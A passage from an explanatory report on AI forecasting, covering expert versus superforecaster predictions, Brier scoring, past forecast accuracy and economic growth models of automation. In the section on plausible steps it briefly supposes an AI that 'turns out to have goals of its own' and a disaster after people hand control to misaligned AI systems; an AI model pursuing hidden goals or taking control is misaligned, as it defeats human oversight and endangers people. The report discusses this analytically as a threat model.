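| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the two groups' forecasts would move close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change theirs. Both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, since many of them already expected it by 2027. Seeing a sign that was already expected can't raise a forecast much. If someone gives the acceleration an 8% chance and is 90% sure of seeing a sign, seeing it can raise that chance to at most 8.9% (8%/0.9). If they are only 30% sure of seeing the sign, it could raise the chance to 18%, in which case its absence would lower the chance to about 4%.

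The pilot also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought that such an acceleration would mean AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Even if both groups agreed that AI research was speeding up, they would still disagree about what to prepare for.

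With so few people, one answer can change a median a lot. Suppose eight experts answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a median of 20%. If someone who says 5% replaces the one who said 80%, the median falls to 12.5%. METR also notes that the eight weren't representative of AI experts and that some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. The gap on extreme events is too wide for one or two unusual answers to explain. The other percentages mainly show that the questions are worth asking a larger group.

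### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around the single most likely date. Military planners plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have enormous consequences and requires preparation. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI the same way and including scenarios in which AGI arrives very soon.

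Some preparations, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, make sense whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Others depend on timing. Officials who impose strict safety rules now are assuming that dangerous AI is close, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that change will be slow. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to state which assumption each policy depends on.

A common argument for planning around early dates is that being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept this only in part. Taken to an extreme, the argument could justify almost any spending on safety, and it leaves out harms that are hard to see, such as research prevented by a badly designed rule.

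### Plausible steps and implausible stories

Suppose a story has five steps: AI automates programming, this greatly speeds up AI research, a rival country steals the best model, the leading company refuses to slow down, and its AI turns out to have goals of its own. Suppose also that each step has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

| Steps completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
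|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting this far | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |

A reader could find every step likely and so believe a story that is five times as likely to be wrong as right. Detail makes this mistake more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

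Sarma and colleagues report that sceptics make this objection to *AI 2027*, while its defenders reply that critics of a step-by-step story have to say which step they reject. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a critic can think each step is likely and still reject the whole story.

The defenders' better answer is that 17% is the chance of only one route to the ending, and other routes may lead there too. If the theft makes no difference to the ending, leaving it out raises the chance to 24%, and entirely different routes would add more. In the AXRP interview, Lifland makes a similar argument about the biological weapon in the race ending. He expects a disaster by some means once people have handed control to AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. A critic who shows that the weapon is unlikely therefore hasn't shown that a disaster is unlikely, and readers who find the weapon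 frighteningly believable have no new reason to expect a disaster.

A second ending reduces the problem somewhat, and the group added one partly because it worried about seeming too confident. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that with unlimited time they would have written a range of futures.

### Whether to attach probabilities

The official sets of scenarios offer a range without probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues consider the future too uncertain to assign probabilities. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and expects the real future to mix elements of several. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they differ from one another. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that each of five scenarios has a 20% chance, or that the middle one is the most likely.

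A set of scenarios without probabilities can hide disagreement. Two officials might both accept all four OECD scenarios as plausible, though one gives accelerating progress a 5% chance and the other 60%. Suppose they are considering a retraining scheme that costs £1 billion now and saves £4 billion if progress accelerates, but nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth the money only if the chance of acceleration is above 25%, so they disagree about it, and they can't see why from the scenarios alone. Both would fund a £50 million team that would save the same amount, because that needs a chance of only 1.25%. Governments can choose cheap preparations from a list of plausible futures, but they need estimates of how likely each future is to choose expensive ones.

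The Government Office for Science's five scenarios overlap, which is a good reason not to give them probabilities. Officials could instead each give a probability for each of the three capability levels underlying the scenarios, because the best AI systems in 2030 can be at only one level. They could keep the scenarios for testing policies. The office would first have to define "most cognitive tasks" precisely enough for people to agree in 2030 on which level AI had reached.

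## How accurate past forecasts have been

If officials give a probability for each level of AI capability, someone can later check those probabilities against events. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and average the results.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that forecasters of all kinds now use. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

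(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and a group of experts had given it 8.6%. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

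Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30 and saying 50% gives 0.25. Two forecasters' average scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions, because anyone can score near zero by choosing easy ones.

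### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, best known for its estimates of the chance of human extinction, also asked about the near future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone and then joined groups, with superforecasters and experts kept separate. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and encouraged explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

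By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results before they occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
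| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

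Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to show that people could beat the rule that continued the trend.

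AI also progressed faster than forecasters expected in an earlier contest. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes forecasts he commissioned of MATH and MMLU scores. After a year, the true scores were in the far upper tail of what forecasters thought possible. Steinhardt had underestimated progress too, so in 2022 he registered forecasts of his own. Sarma and colleagues report that his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities best matched how often things happened. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

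### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the year. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they seemed more likely than most groups to overestimate progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
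|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
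| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with one too high, two nearly exact and two too low. The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. On Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to withhold high scores, since these would suggest that their models were dangerous.

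The survey's forecasts were least accurate for revenue. Its starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, though that doesn't fully explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Respondents also expected public concern to rise far more than it did. Some of the highest forecasts of concern came from people who thought AI would already be causing visible job losses.

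Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median chances they gave were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

### Time horizons in 2026

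Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, but her January 2026 forecast of time horizons was out of date within weeks. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours at the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster pace continued. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 24 takes 2.2 doublings, and Opus 4.6 achieved more than half of them by reaching 12 hours.

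Her March guess of more than 100 hours now looks like an overcorrection. At the recent rate of one doubling every 110 days, November's 40 hours would grow to a little over 50 by the end of the year. By that rough estimate, the January forecast would be too low and the March one too high, each by a factor of about two.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made a later forecast that also looks too low. In Wave 8, which opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that AI would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and came close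 to the other two, with almost eight months left in the year.

The median expert's forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days implies one doubling every 216 days, almost exactly the rate METR had measured for 2019 to early 2025. At METR's later estimate of one doubling every 131 days, the same calculation gives 5.8 hours. The median expert may have expected a slowdown, but extending the earlier trend would have produced almost the same forecast.

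The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030. Superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. If the task length in the Mythos result doubled every 131 days, it would reach eight hours within six months.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 it had recognised a solution to only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, and one question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The median for 2030 was about 20%. AI researchers had been more doubtful in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, cited by Todd. Their median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

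On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude supplied a crucial idea near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. A computer has checked it, and two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement. Todd also counts OpenAI's September solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

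LEAP's question is still open, however. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Clay Institute must accept the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Clay Institute called the Riemann proof historic but wants mathematicians to understand the proof before it awards the prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). It announced the one earlier prize seven years after the solution was published.

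The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the question resolves "no" for 2027, his 2% will earn an almost perfect score of 0.0004, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Because of the same rule, the panel's 20% for 2030 covers only proofs published by the end of 2028, not all proofs by 2030.

One success can't show that the panel's 60% chance by 2040 was too low. The timing is stronger evidence against the panel, which gave a 20% chance by the end of 2030. Seventeen Metaculus users who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median of December 2035. Their question requires the AI to work independently, so a proof that Alpöge guided wouldn't settle it.

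### Todd's scoring and the company leaders

Todd's comparison of forecasts covers the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters did, and the public also did worse than the experts. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
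|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
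| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | 2026 |

Todd expected more of AI than most LEAP panellists did. He blames his misses partly on often choosing a number halfway between the faster trend of 2024 and the slower one, because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the scale where progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

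Company leaders look much worse on other lists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The other four all predicted progress too early, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this false when the six months were up.

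According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. AI may have met that standard in mathematics, but models that can't yet design a useful test of AI seem unlikely to meet it in most disciplines within a few months.

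Some leaders were close, though. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Other companies produced the solutions a few months later than he had suggested. Sceptics have a mixed record as well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI would complete more than four of a list of demanding tasks by the end of 2025. But he dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", and Todd says that forecast anticipated the recent progress in mathematics.

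The verdicts differ partly because when a prediction comes true six months late, the Ledger marks it as a complete miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. The leaders also rarely gave probabilities. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, her forecast will score 0.01, which is very good. We can't tell how confident Musk was, so we don't know whether his claim would score 1, as it would if he was certain, or 0.09, as it would if he meant 30%.

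### Fewer tests than it seems

Many of these underestimates concern the same few measures. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU. The AI Digest survey and LEAP both included FrontierMath, and Cotra's and LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon were both too low. A single cause, such as the success of reinforcement learning, can make all of these forecasts too low at once.

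The four AI results from the tournament are evidence for the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. If instead any AI able to win gold at the Olympiad was bound to reach the other three scores too, the chance of all four is just the chance of the gold medal, which was about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two groups' views should end up 98% confident in the experts' view in the independent case, but only 79% confident in the linked case. The truth is probably closer to the linked case, because the same general improvement in language models raised all four scores.

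### Which forecasts get a score

Counting only settled forecasts before the deadline can exaggerate how often forecasts are too low, because a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Suppose people make ten forecasts of what AI revenue will be at the end of 2026, and five will prove too low and five too high. By October, revenue may already have passed four of the low ones, while none of the high ones has been settled, so all four settled forecasts are underestimates. Todd, for example, expected leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He thinks this may be too high, but in October it was too soon to say.

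How accurate forecasts look also depends on their subject. Most benchmarks cover work that a computer can mark, so the settled forecasts contain little about robots, hospitals or reorganised offices. LEAP does have a question about the physical world, on the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, and the median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2%, because he thought regulators and the need to expand city by city would slow companies down. If he is right, the experts will have overestimated the spread of driverless cars, even though they underestimated AI in mathematics.

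Even accurate benchmark forecasts may be weak evidence of how well AI does real work. Progress has been only somewhat slower than AI 2027 predicted on the measures its authors grade, but Naam calculates that the task lengths in the original scenario are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google measured in their internal work. Customers paid far more for AI than even enthusiastic forecasters expected, which is evidence that it is useful in real work, but they may be paying for help with short tasks or in the hope of larger gains later.

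In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there and how much it will change. The record strongly supports the prediction that AI would become much better at mathematics and programming, and gives some support to the prediction that this would happen fast. The claim that society will change just as quickly has hardly been tested.

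### Whether to raise today's forecasts

A forecaster who has been too low several times might add a correction. LEAP's experts in effect assumed a doubling time of 216 days when the recent figure was 131. If a reader shortened all the experts' waiting times by the same proportion, the median expert's conditional date for artificial general intelligence would move from 2050 to about 2041.

Changing the 2050 date because of these misses would stretch the evidence too far. A reader can correct a specific error, such as the wrong doubling time for software tasks in the forecast of 3.4 hours. But the 2050 date also depends on whether AI can do the parts of every office job that are hardest to check, at what cost, and how soon a panel would agree that it had. A surprise in mathematics is much weaker evidence about those. Panellists may also have adjusted already. LEAP's experts raised their forecasts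 of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026, so a reader who raises them again could count the same surprise twice. Cotra's March guess shows that even a good forecaster can overcorrect after a miss.

Past forecasts give especially little evidence about whose long-term view to trust, because someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what those scores lead to. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about risks by 2100.

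A better way to adjust forecasts for 2040 is to give more probability to early dates while keeping the late ones. Forecasters have repeatedly treated fast progress as very unlikely and then seen it happen, so their ranges were too narrow on that side. But nothing so far rules out a long delay between AI doing well at mathematics and doing well in the rest of the economy. For forecasts of the next year or two, where the same measures and trends still apply, it is reasonable to move the median as well if the forecaster is using an outdated rate of progress.

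Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with a running record of which kinds of forecaster do best. More questions would help most if they covered different subjects, such as AI use in hospitals and household robots as well as programming. Some longer tests are already under way. One question in the tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say in 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought no was far more likely.

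## How economic models build in an assumption about AI capability

Some economists who estimate AI's effect on output, wages or jobs base their assumptions about AI capability on studies of existing systems, while others assume AI will improve along a specified path. Published estimates of the extra growth from AI range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points a year, and much of that gap comes from different assumptions about capability.

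### Measures of exposure

Many estimates start with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Economists usually take the tasks from O*NET, a US government database of about 900 occupations, and have people or a language model rate them. Cunningham lists five such measures published between 2013 and 2023 and notes that METR's time horizon could serve as another.

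The ratings depend on how capable the raters assume AI to be. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates and their assumptions. In one, from March 2023, the bank Goldman Sachs assumed AI could do certain kinds of work up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. It counted a job as likely to be replaced if at least half of its tasks were exposed, and as likely to be helped if 10% to 49% were. By this rule, AI would replace 7% of American jobs, help 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

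Suppose a clerk's job consists of ten equal tasks, four of them at level 4 or below and two at level 5. If AI reaches only level 4, the job is 40% exposed and the clerk counts as helped. If it reaches level 5, exposure rises to 60% and the clerk counts as replaced.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gives the best-known low estimate, first released as a draft in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size:

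gain in total factor productivity (TFP) = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The inputs come from other researchers' studies.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% |
| Exposed tasks that firms would profit from automating within ten years | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% |
| Saving in total costs on those tasks | about 15% |

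The last two rows differ because labour makes up only about 57% of total costs. AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of all tasks, so the gain is 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71% over ten years. A later version of the paper uses a slightly smaller cost saving and gives 0.66%. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the measured savings come from tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%.

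A change this small would barely affect average wages. In Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu expects little disruption to employment but a wider gap between capital and labour income.

The result is very sensitive to the first two inputs. If AI could do 60% of tasks and firms found it worthwhile to automate 60% of those, AI would affect 36% of all tasks. With the same cost saving, the gain would be 5.5%, almost eight times as large. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but chose each input from their own reading of the evidence. According to Cunningham, their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

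### Why the formula fails for large changes

The formula uses each task's share of costs before AI arrives, but a large change in costs changes those shares. Suppose a firm spends £100, of which £60 goes on tasks that AI makes 90% cheaper. The formula gives a gain of 0.6 × 90%, or 54%. But the firm can now produce the same output for £46, so £100 buys 117% more output than before.

If AI then makes the same tasks another 90% cheaper, the formula with the original shares gives another 54% gain. But these tasks now cost the firm only £6, so its total costs fall from £46 to £40.60 and its output per pound rises by just 13%. The formula gives too small a gain at first and too large a gain later. With Acemoglu's original inputs, the error is less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

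The formula also leaves out AI's effects beyond making existing tasks cheaper, such as creating new products or speeding up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones. Acemoglu does state, though, that the result holds so long as AI's effects come from savings on individual tasks.

### Estimates that freeze AI at its current level

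Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts assume no progress in AI. This applies to both Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, which is ten times higher, because both start from what existing systems can do. Economists can therefore disagree widely about the effect of AI even when they assume it won't improve.

| Estimate | Extra growth a year (percentage points) | Assumption about AI |
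|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Saves 25% of labour costs now and 40% in later decades |
| International Monetary Fund, for Europe | 0.2 | Nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's |
| OECD, for the United States | 0.25 to 0.6 | Saves 30% of costs on the tasks it affects |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Reaches level 4 of 7 in difficulty |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, the American group in the second row, allows for some improvement in AI. Its paper *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to Cunningham, the group expects AI to raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, with the boost to annual growth peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fading. Growth would follow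 this pattern if firms gradually adopted a technology that improves only slowly, because once they had all adopted it, output would be higher but would no longer grow any faster. The group also found that employment in jobs that AI could do entirely had fallen by 0.75% since 2021.

One can defend such estimates as answers to a narrower question, which is how much AI like today's would raise productivity if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Policymakers need to know that too, and economists can estimate it from measured savings without guessing how AI will develop. The International Monetary Fund's estimate covers only five years because its staff thought the method couldn't capture AI's longer-term effects.

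That is a defense of the calculation, but not of its use as a forecast for the mid-2030s. The 20% comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do, and the leading models' time horizon on software tasks has since grown from minutes to about a working week. Svanberg and colleagues estimated the 23% for computer vision, not for language models. An economist who still uses both numbers for the next ten years needs a reason to think that the improvement since then makes little difference to most work. Acemoglu's doubts about AI on open-ended tasks are one such reason, but they are themselves a disputed claim about capability.

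### Korinek and Suh's automation frontier

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model AI that improves over time. They divide work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks confused, and order them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain frontier, and only people can do the rest. Korinek and Suh assume that this frontier rises exponentially, at a rate they choose.

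The long-run outcome depends on whether the difficulty of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, the automation frontier eventually passes that limit and machines can do every task, which is Korinek and Suh's definition of AGI. If it doesn't, some tasks always remain for people.

Wages can rise while machines take over tasks because the tasks complement one another. When machines take over the easy ones, people can concentrate on the rest, and each hour they work supports more output. But people also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which makes them less scarce there. With Korinek and Suh's moderate setting for how well tasks can replace one another, one unit of labour and *K* units of machines, the model gives

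output = 1 / (*f*²/*K* + (1 − *f*)²),

wage = output² × (1 − *f*)²,

where *f* is the share of tasks that machines can do. I have set overall productivity to 1 to keep the numbers simple. With four units of machines, the results are:

| Share of tasks machines can do | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Wage | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

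When 60% of tasks are automated, there are 6.7 units of machines for each automated task but only 2.5 units of labour for each human one, so labour is scarce and well paid. At 80%, both figures are 5. A worker then earns only as much as a machine, and the formulas no longer apply, because further automation leaves output and wages unchanged.

More machines can postpone the fall in wages. If firms had built up 16 units of machines by the time 80% of tasks were automatable, the wage would be 6.3 instead of 1. But once 100% of tasks are automatable, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are, because an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine does.

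When some tasks always remain, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. Using Korinek and Suh's formulas and settings, long-run wage growth is:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | 1% | 5% | 9% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage growth | 2% | 10% | 18% | 6% | Wages collapse |

Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9%. Above that, people can't save and invest fast enough to keep labour scarce. Above 18%, wages fall to the machine level even though machines never become able to do everything. A forecast that AI will progress quickly therefore doesn't show whether wages will rise or fall.

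### The four simulated scenarios

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ mainly in how tasks are spread across levels of difficulty.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks only people can do falls by 1% a year | Both grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse; output eventually grows by 18% a year |
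| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; output takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a short time, but never all | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years are inputs. Korinek and Suh took them from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The 18% doesn't come from a measurement of AI either. Once machines can do everything, the model's growth rate is

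(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η*,

where *A* is how much a unit of machines produces in a year (0.5), *ρ* is people's impatience (0.04), *δ* is the share of machines that wears out (0.1), and *η* is how strongly people prefer steady consumption (2). If *A* were 0.3, growth would be 8%.

In Cunningham's table, wages fall by about 85% in the baseline scenario, but that figure comes from a separate example with ten times as much capital as labour. Using the simulations' starting values, I calculate that the wage falls by 64%, from 1.40 to 0.50.

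Everyone keeps a job in all four scenarios because Korinek and Suh let wages fall until firms want to hire every worker. In a country with a minimum wage or unemployment benefits, wages would probably fall less and unemployment would rise. The model can therefore be used to study how much labour is worth to employers, but not to forecast how many people will have jobs.

Korinek and Suh also try other assumptions. If a fixed resource such as land or minerals earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even with business-as-usual automation. If AI also speeds up research, all incomes can rise, including wages. Wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even when machines could do them.

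### GATE

In Korinek and Suh's model, AI improves at the same rate no matter how much anyone spends on it. Epoch AI's GATE, released in March 2025 with a paper and a launch post both titled *GATE*, makes AI progress depend on spending. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computer hardware and research on chips and algorithms. The hardware and research increase effective compute, which raises both the number of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each. These workers raise output, and the planner reinvests part of it.

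The capability assumption is in the step that converts effective compute into the share of tasks automated. Users set how much effective compute is needed to automate all tasks, and how far below that amount automation begins. Between those points, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose the points are eight tenfold increases apart, so each increase automates 12.5% of tasks. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, going from no automation to full automation takes about seven years. With only four tenfold increases between the points, it takes less than four years.

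GATE's default settings produce extremely fast growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated 50% to 70%. Cunningham reports that in the default run, AI can do everything in 2034, when the world economy is ten times its original size.

Such growth seems to conflict with the idea that unautomated tasks hold back the rest. GATE does include this effect, but it is fairly weak at the default setting. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for some tasks and none for the others. From the model's formula, total labour input then rises as follows:

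| Tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers never work again |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |

Even in the pessimistic column, the remaining tasks limit how large the economy can become but still allow a few years of very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho found something similar when they turned on all three of GATE's optional settings that slow growth: workers who can't change tasks, investors who are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and developers who capture little of the benefit their research brings to others. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

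### Doubts about GATE's results

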